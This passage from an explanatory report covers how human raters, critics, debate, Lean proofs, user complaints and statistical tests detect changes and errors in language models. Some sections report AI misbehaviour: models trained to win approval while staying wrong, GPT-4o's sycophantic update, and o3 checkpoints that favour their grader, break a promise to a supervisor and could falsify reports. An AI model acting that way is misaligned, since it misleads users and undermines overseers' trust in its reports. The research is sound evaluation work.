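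The reviewers repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. It doesn't affect the finding that people with time, incentives and the relevant text in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another that was about equally accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different set-up, where training on feedback raised both satisfaction ratings and the amount of misleading language.

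### More time, more tools and a critic

One remedy is to give raters more help, but help from the model under evaluation has a mixed record. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and spent about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on three of every four.

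Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's first answer every time. On the 192 questions where that answer was wrong, they ended up right on only 72, fewer than they would have got by tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies, so the cross-examination sometimes worked.

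A rater comparing two models can't simply defer when the models disagree, so recognising a wrong answer matters more than overall accuracy. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, which made them more often right when the model's own answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

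A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer. It can give a rater a specific claim to check, such as "line 14 fails if the list is empty", which takes a minute, instead of leaving the rater to search the whole answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI and reported the results in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, which is a better measure of capability because the 63 percent figure is itself a preference judgment. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

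The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and these false alarms lower *e*, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a critic raised a rater's catch rate from 44 to 64 percent but also raised the false-alarm rate from 10 to 30 percent, the rater would be no better at telling which of two models is more accurate. A person can filter out some of the false alarms, since teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

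### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

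Judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one answer, chosen regardless of whether it was true, accuracy did not really change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). A weighted vote among several judges did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but a single judge still did only a little better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

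Results varied among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question directly.

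These experiments used the same model for both sides of a debate, so neither side had a more skilled debater. If debate were used to compare two models and each defended its own answers, the more persuasive model might win even when it was wrong. A third model could argue for both answers instead, to keep debating skill equal.

### Running the code

Unlike an essay, a program can be tested, but tests only catch errors in the cases they cover. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study ran the programs and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones from the trained model. That model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. The benchmark used to determine whether each program was correct had an average of 34 tests per problem, written without a time limit.

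If a faulty program had an independent 20 percent chance of failing each test, three tests would catch it 49 percent of the time and 34 tests would catch it almost always. But a program that handles every simple case and fails only on very large inputs will pass any number of simple tests. Raters who run code therefore gain most from tests that someone else has designed to be difficult, or from a critic that suggests where the program might break.

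### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems. Few people could judge even one of the harder papers, and nobody could judge them all. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

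The papers without Lean code still depended on readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal for research at this level.

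Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that it's the intended statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

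About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a statement quickly, but the statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library.

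The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers dealt with several in August 2026, after AI had become very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how they responded by supplying four additional kernels, so that users can check the same proof with each. One of these, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the kernel's creator, recounts how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

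Where such a check exists, the error-spotting rate stays close to 100 percent however hard the problem is, so we can rank two models the way the match ranked the chess engines. Mathematicians could write several hundred open problems in Lean, check the statements carefully, and then give the same list to both models. Someone who understood none of the proofs could count how many each model produced. Mathematicians would still have to read the proofs to judge which model's taught them more.

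## User impressions when a model changes

Most people who use a language model never see two answers side by side. They use one service every day, the company changes something, and after a while some of them say the model has got worse. Such complaints have led one company to find real faults that its own tests missed, but they have also spread when the evidence for a decline was poor.

### How an impression differs from a test

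Someone who says a model has declined is comparing its current answer with a memory of earlier ones, which is a weak basis for comparison. At a market stall, Lars Hall and colleagues had shoppers taste two jams and choose a favourite, then gave them the rejected jam as if it were their favourite and asked them to explain their choice. Jarrett (2010) reports in *What do I want?* that fewer than 20 percent noticed the swap at the time, even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other was bitter grapefruit. If people can miss a difference that large within moments, many will miss a modest change in a model over a month.

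The tasks also change. A new user might start with mostly easy requests and hand over harder ones as trust grows. Suppose a model succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 70 percent of hard ones. A user whose tasks are 20 percent hard will see it succeed 90 percent of the time. Once 60 percent of the tasks are hard, the same model will succeed only 80 percent of the time and fail twice as often as before.

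Users usually know, or suspect, that the company has changed something, so their judgment is not blind. The people who post about a model are also not a random sample of its users, because those who notice no difference have little reason to say so.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

A user's report that "the model got worse" can be right or wrong in the same ways as a judge's verdict in a detection experiment. If the model has declined, the report is a hit, and failing to notice the decline is a miss. If the model has not declined, the report is a false alarm.

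A hypothetical example shows how many false alarms to expect. Suppose a service has a million regular users who each ask 50 questions a week, and 10 percent of answers are bad as long as the model doesn't change. The average user then gets five bad answers a week, but some get more by chance. Any user who gets ten or more in a week decides that the model has declined. The table compares an ordinary week with one in which the share of bad answers has risen to 12 percent.

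| | Users who think it got worse | Users who don't |
|---|---|---|
| No change (10% bad) | 24,500 (false alarms) | 975,500 |
| Real decline (12% bad) | 71,000 (hits) | 929,000 (misses) |

If 1% of the disappointed users post about it, the service will get about 245 public complaints in a week when the model hasn't changed. Another 34,000 users will have at most one bad answer that week, but few of them will post that the model has improved.

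A single complaint is weak evidence of a decline. If a decline like this is present in one week out of twenty, only 13 percent of the users who believe in a decline are right. The total number of complaints is more informative, because a real decline raises it from 245 to 710, a much larger increase than chance would produce if users decided independently whether to post. But users influence one another. One popular thread can persuade people with ordinary grievances to post them too, and if it triples the share of disappointed users who post, complaints rise to 735 with no change in the model. A company could avoid this problem by asking a random sample of users to rate the last answer they received, because the thread would not affect who was asked.

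### Labels and identical samples

Knowing about a change to something can also alter how people judge it. Sörqvist, Hedblom and colleagues (2013), in *Who Needs Cream and Sugar When There Is Eco-Labeling?*, gave 44 people two cups of coffee from the same thermos and told them that one was "eco-friendly". Twenty-seven preferred that cup. This overall result could easily be luck, since 44 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 17 percent of the time. But of the 23 people who cared about buying sustainable products, 17 chose the "eco-friendly" cup, while the other 21 people split almost evenly.

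In a second experiment, the researchers revealed which cup was supposedly eco-friendly only after people had chosen. They told half the participants that their choice was the ordinary coffee. People in that half with strong environmental views were still willing to pay extra for the cup they had rejected. What people will pay for a product therefore reflects their values as well as its taste, which is a reason not to treat subscriptions or cancellations as a measure of a model's quality.

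In *Disambiguating authenticity*, O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács (2017) had 96 people taste four pieces of chocolate from the same package, each with a card describing its maker. One card emphasised the maker's moral values and another the maker's craft. People rated the pieces differently, offered more for their favourite than for the others, and chose one to take home. The researchers questioned them afterwards and found that nobody had suspected the pieces were identical.

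Impressions of the same chocolate would vary from piece to piece anyway, and the study had no tasting without description cards, so it can't show how much of the variation came from the cards. The study is better evidence that people readily find differences between identical things when told to expect them.

People state preferences between identical products even without labels. In 1980 Ennis and Collins mailed smokers two cigarettes from the same production run, and 40 percent preferred one, 40 percent preferred the other and 20 percent had no preference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, included a "placebo" pair of identical samples in tests of potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most consumers stated a preference between the identical samples, even though they could choose "no preference". Asking people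 to rate how much they liked each sample produced somewhat fewer false preferences than asking them which they preferred.

Sensory scientists now use pairs of identical samples as a baseline. The share of people who state a preference between identical samples is called the identicality norm, and it depends on the type of product. Results for two different products should be compared with that norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) warn in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that one earlier test for doing so gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) also describe using identical pairs to identify and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. This could remove people who answered honestly, because two sips from one carton can taste slightly different and a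 person may prefer one of them.

An announced model update combines both effects. Users who have heard about it expect a difference, and they will find one because no two answers are alike.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In the spring and summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazier or less intelligent. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that people who used the model more heavily were noticing problems they had previously missed.

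OpenAI still offered developers a version from March alongside one from June, so outsiders could compare them. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published a comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent. The share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent.

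Many readers took this as proof that the model had become much worse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They also tried numbers that were not prime, and found that neither version was really working out the answer. Whatever the number, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as pasted, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

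Users were therefore right that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and the change would have caused problems for anyone whose software depended on unformatted code. The test did not show that the model had become less capable, but its flaws did not show that the users were wrong, since they had complained about many tasks that nobody measured.

### Faults at Anthropic

Two years later, users of Anthropic's Claude models were right that some answers had become worse, not just different. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, confirms that bugs had degraded some answers since August 5. In it, the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. Anthropic eventually found three, all in the systems that run the models rather than in the models.

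One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that a routine change on August 29 made the bug much more common, and that it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

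In a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason may be that the drop in average accuracy was too small to detect reliably. If misrouted requests were answered correctly 60 percent of the time instead of 80, and 0.8 percent of requests were affected, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, while the standard error of a 500-question evaluation is about 1.8 points. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

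The fault could be much more obvious to an individual user. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so the bad answers came in clusters. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A few of them might have received many bad answers in one afternoon while most of their colleagues noticed nothing, which would explain why the reports looked contradictory.

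The type of complaint also mattered. Users will say "Claude feels dumber today" even when the model is working properly. They are unlikely to imagine seeing Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence, so even a few reports of that are strong evidence of a fault.

Much the same thing happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

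| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Faster replies, but users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's pause | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse programming |

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated display change hid the deletion bug in most sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Its effect showed up only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation and scores on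 one of them fell by 3 percent.

Users deserve less credit for noticing the first change because Anthropic had announced it in the product. Anthropic's own tests had also found slightly lower intelligence at the new setting. The deletion bug is a better example of detection because nobody had told users about it, and "forgetful and repetitive" is what one would expect from a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning.

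These cases prove that users can detect faults that a company's tests miss. They don't show how often complaints are justified, because companies publish postmortems when they find a fault but rarely publish a detailed account when they investigate and find nothing.

### The Gemini poll

In autumn 2026 the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reports the results of more than 1,200 votes in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*. Over 60 percent said it had got worse, just under 20 percent said it had not, 14.6 percent were unsure, and 5.6 percent did not use Gemini.

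The voters were not a random sample of Gemini users, so the usual margin of sampling error for that many votes, about 3 points, does not apply. The poll's presentation also encouraged readers to say that Gemini had got worse. It appeared at the end of an article headed *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), after the writer's own complaints about Gemini and several from Reddit. Readers could vote that Gemini had got worse or that it hadn't, but not that it had improved.

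It is also unclear what the readers were judging. The article covered Gemini as a phone assistant, chatbot and image generator. Google had recently tightened the usage limits for free and low-paying users, and one quoted user blamed an update that introduced low, medium and high settings. A reader who ran out of free requests sooner than before could truthfully vote that Gemini had got worse even if its answers were just as good.

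So the poll is good evidence that many of the site's readers were unhappy with Gemini, but it tells us almost nothing about whether its models had become less capable, though some may have. The site could have learned more by asking the same question about two or three other assistants. If 55 percent of readers had also said that ChatGPT and Claude were getting worse, the Gemini figure would look like part of a general mood. An even better control would be a model that people had downloaded to their own computers and never updated, since any decline they reported would have to be mistaken.

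### The GPT-5 backlash and blind comparisons

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and ChatGPT's other models with GPT-5 for everyone at once, and users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. One angry Reddit post got 10,000 upvotes, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. But ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to Platformer, so the upvotes came from about one user in 70,000. They show that some people cared a great deal, but they don't measure how many preferred the old model.

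Two blind comparisons give better evidence of which model users prefer. In one, visitors to an anonymous developer's voting site chose between unlabelled answers in 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. This group was self-selected, and individual results were noisy, since someone with no preference would choose the same model in at least seven of ten rounds about a third of the time.

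Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a larger and more careful study at its own expense. In 850 conversations, 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts, and both GPT-4o and GPT-5 replied. Surge randomly assigned the labels "Model A" and "Model B" each time. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with 9 percent tied.

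Surge calls this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but it falls short of statistical significance. The percentages correspond to about 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5. If evaluators had no preference overall and the conversations were independent, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(408 + 366), or about 28. The lead is therefore

z = (408 − 366) / 28 ≈ 1.5

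standard deviations from zero, and a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. Significance at the usual 5 percent level requires a z of 1.96. Some evaluators held more than one conversation, so the true evidence is probably a little weaker still. Without ties, GPT-4o won 53 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 56. A study would need about 2,000 decisive votes to have a good chance of detecting a lead that small.

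However, the evaluators did notice differences between the models. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in only 2 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. This matches OpenAI's effort to reduce sycophancy after it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. Evaluators also found GPT-4o more natural and GPT-5 better at asking follow-up questions. One evaluator wanted practical advice and found GPT-4o's reassurance excessive, while another felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind the question. Opposite preferences like these may therefore have cancelled each other out.

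The study could not test whether GPT-5 was better at reasoning. Surge told evaluators to choose topics that would bring out personality, such as venting and sensitive life advice, and left out science and advanced reasoning. Surge also used the chat version of GPT-5, as did the voting site, which had reasoning turned off. GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on a programming benchmark with reasoning turned on, against 30.8 percent for GPT-4o, so people in both comparisons could not see most of that gain.

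The backlash was one-sided even though blind preferences were nearly even, partly because people who liked GPT-5 better had nothing to demand. Many complaints were also about things that a blind comparison leaves out. OpenAI had removed the old models without warning, which disrupted some people's work routines and took away what others regarded as a companion. An evaluator who first uses both models in a single conversation can't feel the loss of either. The blind results are evidence against the claim that most people found GPT-5's answers worse, but they don't make those other complaints unreasonable.

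### Testing for a change without raters

Users who suspect that a provider has swapped or altered a model can test this statistically instead of relying on impressions. They need either saved answers from the original model or the ability to run it themselves.

Since one model's answers vary, the test has to compare whole distributions of answers. Suppose a user collected ten answers to each of 50 prompts in March and does the same in April. A program scores how similar any two answers to the same prompt are, for instance by the share of positions at which their characters match. The user then calculates

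*D* = (average similarity among March answers) + (average similarity among April answers) − 2 × (average similarity between March and April answers)

If the model hasn't changed, a March answer should resemble an April answer as much as it resembles another March answer, so *D* should be close to zero. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, *D* is 0.12.

To test whether a *D* of 0.12 could be due to chance, the program shuffles the labels "March" and "April" among the answers to each prompt and recalculates *D*, perhaps a thousand times. If only three of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Degree-of-difference testing uses the same logic, but with a human taster instead of a program.

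Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77 percent against a range of alterations, such as compressing the model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta released.

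Such a test detects any difference, including harmless ones. Suppose users asked a model for a random number from 1 to 10, and it said "7" in 60 percent of 200 replies last month and 45 percent of 200 replies this month. The difference would be statistically significant (z = 3.0), but no user would care. The difference might also come from a change to the hidden instructions or the hardware rather than the model. To support the claim that any change is too small to matter, a provider needs an equivalence test with a stated limit.

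To find out whether the model got worse, a user needs questions with known answers, and a real drop is easier to detect if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 77 percent. If each version had answered a different random set, this drop would not be significant (z = 1.6). With the same questions, the user can count the answers that changed. If 60 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the same drop is clearly significant (z = 30/√90 = 3.2), because the questions on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

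Automated tests also raise false alarms and miss faults. A user who runs one every day at the 5 percent significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests has a 45 percent chance of not appearing in 100 test requests, and if routing keeps sending an account to the same servers, the tester may never encounter it. Users who encounter such a fault can help most by reporting the prompt, the time and the faulty answer, so that engineers can try to reproduce it. In 2026 Anthropic said that reports of this kind had allowed it to find the bugs that its own tests had missed.

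## What this means for training on human feedback

When raters make mistakes in the judgments used for training, the next model may learn the behavior they wrongly preferred, whereas voters' mistakes on a leaderboard only place a model a few ranks too high or too low.

### How votes shape a model

A reward model gives every answer a score *r*. Developers usually fit these scores to raters' choices with the same Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses to rank whole models, so the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

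P = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ is again the logistic function. The reward model can also score answers that nobody has read, so it can stand in for the raters while the developer trains the language model. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this process:

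new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Raters' errors affect training on human feedback differently depending on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors favour each answer equally often, whereas systematic errors lead many raters to favour the same kind of answer, such as the longer one.

### Random errors waste data

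Suppose either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and a rater's label is right with probability *p*. The information in the label, in bits, is

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A label that is always right carries one bit, and a coin toss carries none. For labels that are right 57 and 76 percent of the time, the formula gives

*I*(0.57) = 1 − 0.462 − 0.524 = 0.014 bit

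*I*(0.76) = 1 − 0.301 − 0.494 = 0.205 bit

About 14 labels on pairs with a d' of 0.25 provide as much information as one label on a pair with a d' of 1.0. A developer who collects labels on pairs well below the threshold of perception therefore gets very little information for the money.

Mistakes on such pairs also do little harm, since the two answers are almost equally good. Raters' inconsistency helps the reward model learn how much better one answer is than the other. A 57 to 43 split implies a gap of 0.28 between the two scores, and a 76 to 24 split implies a gap of 1.15. If raters always chose the better answer, however small its advantage, their votes would show only which answer was better.

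Carelessness loses more information because it also affects easy pairs. If raters who would be right 76 percent of the time click at random on half the pairs, they are right only 63 percent of the time, and the information per label falls from 0.205 to 0.049 bit. But random clicks don't favour either answer, so they make the gaps between scores look smaller without reversing them. The developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

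### Systematic errors get worse with more data

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 55 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The majority of 101 independent votes will favour agreement 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 votes practically always will. This is Condorcet's argument about juries, applied to jurors who are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. If raters' average log-odds favour agreement and the reward model has the right form, it will learn to favour agreement even with unlimited data.

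Training then enlarges the bias. Suppose the language model initially agrees with the mistaken belief half the time, and the reward model has learned the raters' 55 percent preference. By the formula above, the odds of agreement become (0.55/0.45)^β. The model then agrees 55 percent of the time with a β of 1, 73 percent with a β of 5, and 88 percent with a β of 10. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time before training, a β of 10 would raise this to only 7 percent.

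The same thing happens with any feature that raters notice more easily than correctness. Suppose an answer with a warm opening sentence wins 57 percent of votes against the same answer without it, while removing a factual error wins only 52 percent because most raters miss the error. Adding the warm opening would raise the reward 3.5 times as much as correcting the error. The opening is probably also easier to learn, since one kind of opening suits many prompts but each factual error needs its own correction. In the two-part preference model, this means training will mostly improve style.

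Shapira and colleagues checked how common a bias towards agreeing with the user is in publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and compared the scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

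The reward models therefore favoured correction more often than not. The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from raters, since some of it could come from the reward models' own errors. But Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness.

Raters who share a bias will agree with each other. The bias may come from shared taste, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working conditions can also affect all raters in the same way. If they all have too little time to check facts, they may agree closely on the wrong answer.

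### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users shows that a systematic error can be hard to detect before release. Its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

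OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the update:

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |
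| Monitoring after release | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals | Clear problem within two days |

The user trial may have accurately measured what users liked. But people can sincerely like an answer that flatters them, so their approval was no evidence against sycophancy. The trial was also a poor check on the training because both used thumbs ratings. If a developer trains a model to earn more thumbs-up and it does, that shows the training worked, but not that the answers improved in any other way.

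The automatic evaluations could not have detected the sycophancy directly either, because none of those required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this model could harm ordinary users by encouraging impulsive decisions or reinforcing negative emotions.

The testers noticed a difference but did not identify it as sycophancy, so OpenAI had only a vague warning to weigh against the favourable numbers. A measure of sycophancy could have shown what the testers were reacting to.

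OpenAI said user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem, but it did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the exact cause remains uncertain. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, said that behaviour problems can block a release even when user trials look good, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings should help if people tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend on it.

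### Learning what the grader wants

A model might earn high scores because it does what its developers intended or because it has learned to predict what its grader rewards. The two look the same until the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training models on thousands of invented documents. In the documents for one copy of a model, OpenAI's grader rewarded one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leaders, wanted another. In the documents for a second copy, the styles were swapped. If both copies followed the grader, they would write in opposite styles.

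The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders.

In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

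| Version | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, and much less often when it didn't. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller or uncertain on some of these tasks. The wording of the documents might have made the grader seem more important than the other parties, but that would not explain why the grader's influence grew during training.

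The "grader" in the study was an automatic system for scoring code, so the study doesn't directly show what happens with human raters. A reward model trained on people's votes is also an automatic grader, and a language model could raise its own score by learning what that grader rewards. But what a reward model scores highly may be harder to work out than whether a program passes its tests, and a model that reasons about graders while programming may not do so in conversation. The evidence from Wen and colleagues that training can raise human approval without improving correctness is more relevant to human raters, although it doesn't show whether their models were reasoning about the raters.

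Researchers could adapt the method to test this. One copy of a model would read that human raters reward confident answers and that users want to hear about doubts. The other copy would read that raters reward admitting doubts and that users want confident answers. If training on human feedback made the model favor the raters' preferences over the users', ratings would become a less reliable guide to how the model behaves with users.

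### Remedies for random error

One way to get more from each comparison is to record how strong the preference is. In Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, the data came from 227 crowd workers, with four judgments of each pair. The researchers trained reward models to predict larger score gaps for pairs with a stronger preference, and tried three ways of estimating that strength:

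| Measure of strength | Effect on a reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | +3.0 points |
| Whether the rater called the preference clear or slight | +0.6 points, not significant |
| How quickly the rater answered | No benefit |

The reward model needed about 30 percent fewer pairs to match ordinary training when agreement was the measure. That doesn't necessarily save money, because measuring agreement requires several judgments of each pair. Response times might work better in a simpler task. These raters also had to give reasons and answer other questions, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

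The method discards ties, but a developer can use them. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an approach that treats a tie as half a vote for each answer. The reward model then fits the tie best by giving both answers the same score. This is appropriate if the answers are equally good. But if one contains an error that the raters missed, training on the tie pushes the reward model to ignore the error.

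Developers can also avoid pairs of answers that are too close in quality. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score answers from 0 to 9 and found that pairs two or three points apart were the most useful for training. Labels on very close pairs are unreliable, and pairs with a very large gap may teach the model little it doesn't already know. Because a model gave the scores, the best gap for human raters could be different.

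Another remedy is to identify careless raters. This is difficult when the raters are ordinary users, because the company can't choose their prompts or plant errors in the answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger one with probability μ, then a user whose attentiveness is η, from 0 to 1, should choose it with probability

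P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Someone who always clicks at random has an η of 0 and chooses each model half the time. The company can estimate η from a user's history and train only on labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

The votes alone can't determine both μ and η. A user who chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts estimate μ from a few tens of comparisons. But if experts prefer the stronger model in 30 of 50 comparisons, the 95 percent interval for μ runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, too wide to be much help. Each user must also supply many votes. With a μ of 0.6, it takes about 150 comparisons to reliably distinguish a fully attentive user from one clicking at random.

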